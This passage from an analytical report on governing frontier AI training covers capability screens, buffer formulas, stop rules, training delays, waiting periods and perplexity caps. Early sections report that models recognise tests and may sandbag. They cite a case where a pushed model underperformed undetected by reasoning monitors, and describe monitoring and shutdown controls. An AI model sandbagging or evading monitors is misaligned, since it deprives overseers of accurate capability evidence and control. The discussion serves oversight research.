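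Harder tests, like the one OpenAI built after Astra's perfect score on a public hacking benchmark, can fix this for a while. To keep a screen useful for a 90-day run, the developer has to prepare tests that the old model fails almost completely and that a model with 10 times the compute might still not finish. If no such test exists for a threshold, the developer can assume the model has crossed it and apply the safeguards, as leading companies already do for known biological weapons.

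Models that recognize tests are a harder problem because they could *sandbag*, or deliberately score below their ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that can distinguish testing from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. That figure probably undercounts recognition, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

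There is less evidence that models hide dangerous abilities of their own accord. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected by monitors that read its reasoning, but in these experiments staff had pushed the model to evade the monitors. The result still shows that the company can't rely on reading what the model writes to notice sandbagging.

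Fine-tuning is a better response to sandbagging. If staff train a copy of the model on similar tasks and reward correct answers, a model that has been holding back should improve quickly. Testing a series of checkpoints also helps, because a model that starts to sandbag between the 2× and 4× marks would score below the trend in its earlier results. The Frontier Model Forum advises further testing when a score is unexpectedly low, since the cause may be either the test setup or the model.

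Early checkpoints may be less prone to the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that researchers found reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities was alone enough to make OpenAI's o3 reason about how it would be graded. A pretraining checkpoint with only light fine-tuning has had much less of that training. This is encouraging for screens during pretraining, but it doesn't help with the later stages, which have produced much of the recent progress.

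None of these replies lets a developer prove an ability is absent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are insufficient to rule out any given harmful capability. A high score on a screen is therefore much stronger evidence of an ability than a low score is of its absence, so staff still need the screen on day 72 after a low score on day 39.

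## Safety buffers, stop rules and speed limits

Even a good test schedule will sometimes give a wrong or late result. A developer can allow for this by leaving more room below the threshold, by finishing the safeguards before training starts, or by holding the run until the results are in. All of these take time or money, and in late 2026 developers and their critics argued largely about whether one company should accept the delays and expense alone.

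### How large a buffer to leave

The earlier condition for late results also gives the smallest safety buffer that is large enough:

*B* = *k* + *rd*/*T*

As before, the test starts at *k* times the old model's effective compute and takes *d* days, the old run lasted *T* days, and the new run gains effective compute *r* times as fast. The table gives *B* for *T* = 90.

| Speed of the new run (*r*) | Test at 4×, taking 21 days | Test at 2×, taking 21 days | Test at 2×, taking 3 days |
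|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 8 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 11 | 9 | 3 |

Testing faster and earlier can replace most of the buffer. At *r* = 30, a developer that moves from a 21-day test at 4× to a 3-day screen at 2× needs a buffer of 3 instead of 11. But a quick screen is more likely to underestimate the model's capabilities. If a checkpoint performs in tests as though it had half its real effective compute, the developer must double the buffer to 6.

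A run that lasts as long as the previous one ends with *r* times the old model's effective compute. If the old model was more than a factor of *r* below the threshold, pretraining alone cannot bring the new model to it, and the developer can work this out before the run starts.

Staff still have to turn the buffer into a test score. Suppose, as before, that the capability threshold is 50% success on a 50-step task. If the error rate per step halves with every fourfold rise in effective compute, a buffer of 6.3 puts the alert threshold at 17% success. If the error rate halves with every doubling, the same buffer puts it at 1%, and a buffer of 11 puts it at 0.03%. Few tests could measure a rate of 3 successes in 10,000 attempts. A model at that threshold would succeed 44% of the time on a 5-step version of the task, so the developer could set the alert at that score instead.

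A buffer that is too wide sets off the alarm long before a model is dangerous. At the 9-fold annual rate in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer triggers the alarm about 10 months before the model reaches the threshold, and a 30-fold buffer about a year and a half before. If safeguards follow automatically, biologists and security researchers may spend that time getting refusals from a model that is not dangerous. Experts would also have to examine every new model, and the alarm would no longer help them decide which ones deserve most attention.

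Adjusting the buffer to the compute plan makes more sense than keeping it fixed. A developer could keep the buffer narrow while its training runs grow slowly and widen it a few months before a large datacenter opens. Google DeepMind's adjustable alert thresholds allow this.

### Having safeguards ready before training

The formula so far ignores the time a developer needs to act on a result. If safeguards take another *s* days, the buffer becomes *k* + *r*(*d* + *s*)/*T*. Restricting access to a checkpoint takes perhaps a day, which barely changes the buffer. But if stronger security for the weights takes 90 days, then at *r* = 10, with a 21-day test at 4×, the required buffer is about 16. The run ends at only 10 times the old model's compute, so the alarm would have to sound before the run started, and the developer may as well build the security first.

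Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4, when it began preparing safeguards before tests had shown a need for them. The approach works best for dangers the developer can identify in advance. Classifiers for biological weapons don't guard against unexpected hacking ability, although securing the weights helps prevent theft of a model with either capability.

Some safeguards also have to grow with the cluster. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions as a whole. With an overhead of about 20%, a developer that runs agents on 200,000 new chips needs the equivalent of another 40,000 to monitor them. If the site plan leaves out this extra capacity, the developer will be under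 pressure to start the agents first and monitor them later.

Other safeguards, such as the containment during research in OpenAI's November account, don't depend on cluster size. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that when staff order a research job to stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds.

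Deciding to stop takes longer, about an hour if staff use all the time that OpenAI's August rules allow. At *r* = 10, an hour of training adds less than 0.5% of the old model's compute, so the wait barely changes what the model can do. But an hour's delay could matter a lot if thousands of agents were already attacking something.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

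The guidelines cover a stage that rules based on training operations tend to miss, but OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that when developers leave the details of such commitments for later, outsiders have little to assess before the risk arrives, and that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. OpenAI attributes the delay to new abilities that emerge at each level and make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft. This fairly explains why the safety arguments are weak, but it is also a reason to be careful about starting a run that depends on one.

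### Three places for a stop rule

Stop rules can apply before a large training run, during it, or before staff use the finished model. Developers have stopped or waited at each point, but rarely under a rule that would require them to do so again.

| Point | What developers have done | A possible stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before a frontier run on a new cluster | OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a large run once | No run above a set size until staff have a forecast, test results and secure storage for the weights |
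| At set multiples during the run | Anthropic's first policy set tests at 4×; current halts depend on capability instead | Training pauses at 2×, 4× and 8× until the screen results are in |
| Before internal deployment | Anthropic has held a 24-hour review and promised a 14-day wait for one kind of use | No wide internal use until the slow tests are finished |

The safest time to stop a run is at the start, because there is no new model yet to steal or misuse. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* proposes that developers declare in advance whether a run is likely to approach a risk threshold. A stop rule could build on that declaration. If the planned increase in effective compute exceeds the last model's distance from the threshold, the developer would have to finish the safeguards before starting or limit the run to less compute.

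The rule should count the run's total compute across all sites. Otherwise a developer could start training on an old cluster and move to the new one later. Any rule applied before the run begins relies on a forecast, and forecasts are least accurate at that stage.

Pausing training at set multiples to test the model provides evidence from the model itself, and the buffer then only has to exceed the growth between tests. On a 90-day run, pausing at 2×, 4× and 8× would add 9 days with 3-day screens or 63 days with 21-day tests.

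Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. At that price, leaving the chips idle costs about $125 million for 3 days and about $875 million for 21 days. The real loss would be smaller, because the chips could serve customers or run small experiments during the pause, and staff can resume training from the last checkpoint. Still, the difference in cost shows why a developer might accept a 3-day pause for a screen but resist a 21-day pause for a full set of expert tests.

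METR found that several policies have conditions for halting development, but a halt that requires a confirmed threshold crossing can't begin until the slow tests are done. Confirming that Astra was Critical took OpenAI 25 days, and it was never clear that OpenAI's strict halt applied. A rule that stops the run when staff *cannot rule out* a crossing would act earlier but cause more false alarms.

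Before internal deployment, the developer has a finished model and can test it properly, but the tests may still miss something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose limited internal use revealed failures that the existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. So a rule for internal deployment needs a way to withdraw the model as well as a condition for letting staff use it.

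### Anthropic's training delay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but wrote that with current models an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The essay proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, coordinating among democratic countries' companies and governments, and then coordinating worldwide. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to by itself.

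The second essay went further and announced a pretraining delay of at least six weeks for work on security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. This is the clearest public case of a leading developer postponing a large pretraining run to finish safeguards first, but this one decision does not oblige Anthropic to delay later runs.

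The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group's wider objection, given in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

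These views are compatible. The delay may use up much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, because research continues inside the company and at its rivals. Neither figure measures whether the delay achieved its main purpose. Six weeks of security work would be worthwhile if it protected the new model's weights from theft, even if the model appeared on almost the same date.

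New capacity can also make up some of the time lost to a late start. Suppose a 90-day run starts 42 days late, and a new site doubles its speed from the day it starts. The run finishes on day 87. If it had started on time and received the same chips on day 42, it would have finished on day 66. Starting six weeks late therefore delays the finished model by only three weeks. A developer that wants a fixed amount of extra time has to put the delay at the end of the run or limit the chips.

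### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up its own development. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that the waits would total 84 days if six more generations separate current models from one that nobody can stop, and considered that hopelessly inadequate.

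Even 84 days may be too high, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, while researchers can keep using the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) allowed for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* by using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and 60-day waits would delay it by about four months.

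The 14-day wait therefore does little to slow progress and is more useful as time for testing. It allows a 3-day screen and perhaps a first round of expert work, but a 21-day test would still be unfinished when researchers began using the model. The wait also adds proportionally more time as clusters get faster. It adds 14% to a 100-day training run, but with eight times the chips the same training would take 12.5 days, and the wait would more than double that.

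The promise covers only capabilities research. Anthropic's staff could still use the new model on the first day for other work, such as writing security software. Whether this gap is serious depends on what the model is allowed to access.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making a longer wait compulsory. The essay bases its outline for legislation on five principles:

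- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI.

Under the fourth principle, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

A 21-day test is too long for a 14-day wait, but a 60-day wait would leave more than five weeks after the test to repeat an unclear result or build a new test, as OpenAI had to do for Astra. The rule would also work at any speed of training, because the wait starts when the model is finished. It would not protect the weights during the wait, and the developer would still decide whether a model was significantly more capable unless the law gave that decision to someone else.

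Embedded evaluators could help with that. With employee-like access, they would know when a run had started, how much compute it had used and whether staff were already using the model. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Without them, outsiders could confirm that a company had published a rule but would have trouble checking when the waiting period began.

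Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with two other parts of Amodei's proposal: federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz was less convinced by Amodei's optimism that careful operation can make the risks very small. If that optimism is wrong, a 90-day wait would give staff time to find a problem but not necessarily to solve it.

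The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the capacity of the largest datacenter keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time.

A growth limit is attractive because it would make a developer spread a jump in compute over a longer period, but compliance would be hard to measure. A single model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be uncertain by several points, while the record rises by about 14 points a year. An agency looking at one new model might therefore be unable to tell whether the developer had broken the limit. It would do better to combine the score with the size of the training run and the results of its own tests.

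### Common limits on perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit based on *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Its logarithm is the loss used in scaling laws. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's log-perplexity as about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code. If the logarithm is natural, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (e^−0.99). A log-perplexity of 0.7 would correspond to about 50%.

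Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

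OpenAI's loss was falling by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, and at that rate a developer would pass through the window from 0.7 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would have taken 11 months. Under Kaplan's 2020 scaling law with α = 0.05, crossing the window takes roughly 1.8 times as much compute, ignoring the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The true multiple is probably higher because of that remaining loss, but a fourfold increase in compute could plausibly take a model across the window in a single run.

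The proposal's main strength is that staff can easily measure loss throughout pretraining, so they can watch a run approach the limit however fast the cluster is. They would need to leave some margin because loss drops when they lower the learning rate near the end. In the experiment on diffusion language models, that step improved loss by 2.45%. At a loss of 0.7, the same percentage would be about 0.017, or most of the window.

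*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that perplexity per token is not comparable between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54. Under a limit of 0.70, the second model would appear to have passed the limit when the first had only just reached it.

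Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the mathematics, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint was that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

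Post-training is a more serious problem, because perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have barely affected the reasoning models released in between.

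Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress comes from sources other than lower perplexity, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. After adjusting for differences in how the models split text, Ivanov found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable reasoning models. So about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) did not come from lower perplexity, and a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. The leading closed models may differ, and a developer that could no longer improve its pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

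A company could also cheat by raising its model's perplexity. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suspected that developers could do this easily while barely reducing the abilities they cared about. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be capable of almost anything else. Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be easier to game, provided nobody deliberately sabotaged the result.

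Stein-Perlman would rather cap the compute that companies use. Such a cap directly addresses sudden jumps in compute and covers research as well as training. But it misses gains in efficiency, which is why a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a better measure than compute alone. A cap can also lead to a sudden jump when it is lifted. If a company's datacenter capacity doubles every seven months while a cap keeps its usage constant for 14 months, lifting the cap allows a fourfold jump at once. To avoid this, regulators would have to raise the cap gradually.

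On 30 November 2026, OpenAI endorsed limits in more general terms in *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing beyond each capability threshold. Downes (2026) dismissed the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. It does lack numbers, and a limit that changes with people's abilities could be almost anything. But the second principle at least puts the burden of proof on the developer, and OpenAI offered it as a starting point for shared standards.

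### Whether one company can bind itself

In its current policy, Anthropic argues against strict promises by a single developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses much of its influence. Anthropic therefore makes some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do. Amodei's essays follow the same pattern, with a 14-day wait if Anthropic acts alone and a 60- to 90-day wait if a law applies to everyone.

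Häggström rejects the reasoning, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be policing itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

The case for conditional commitments is much stronger for long delays than for short ones. A company that stops for a year could easily fall behind, and its absence might not make anyone safer. But a 3-day screen, or even a 21-day test, is shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading companies. A developer that has just opened a much larger datacenter than its rivals is also likely to gain a lead, so it has time to wait when waiting is most useful. A company using its new site to catch up has less time to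 spare.

If each company promises to stop only when the others do, they may all continue while truthfully saying they are willing to stop. Each company also needs a way to see what the others are doing, which is difficult when nobody outside a company knows how much of a datacenter it is using for one model.

Companies could solve this by agreement, but Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for joint action by developers, together with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. Lifland would start with a pause in AI research and development and use the time to seek an international agreement, because the slowdown the AI Futures Project wants is much longer than the American lead over China.
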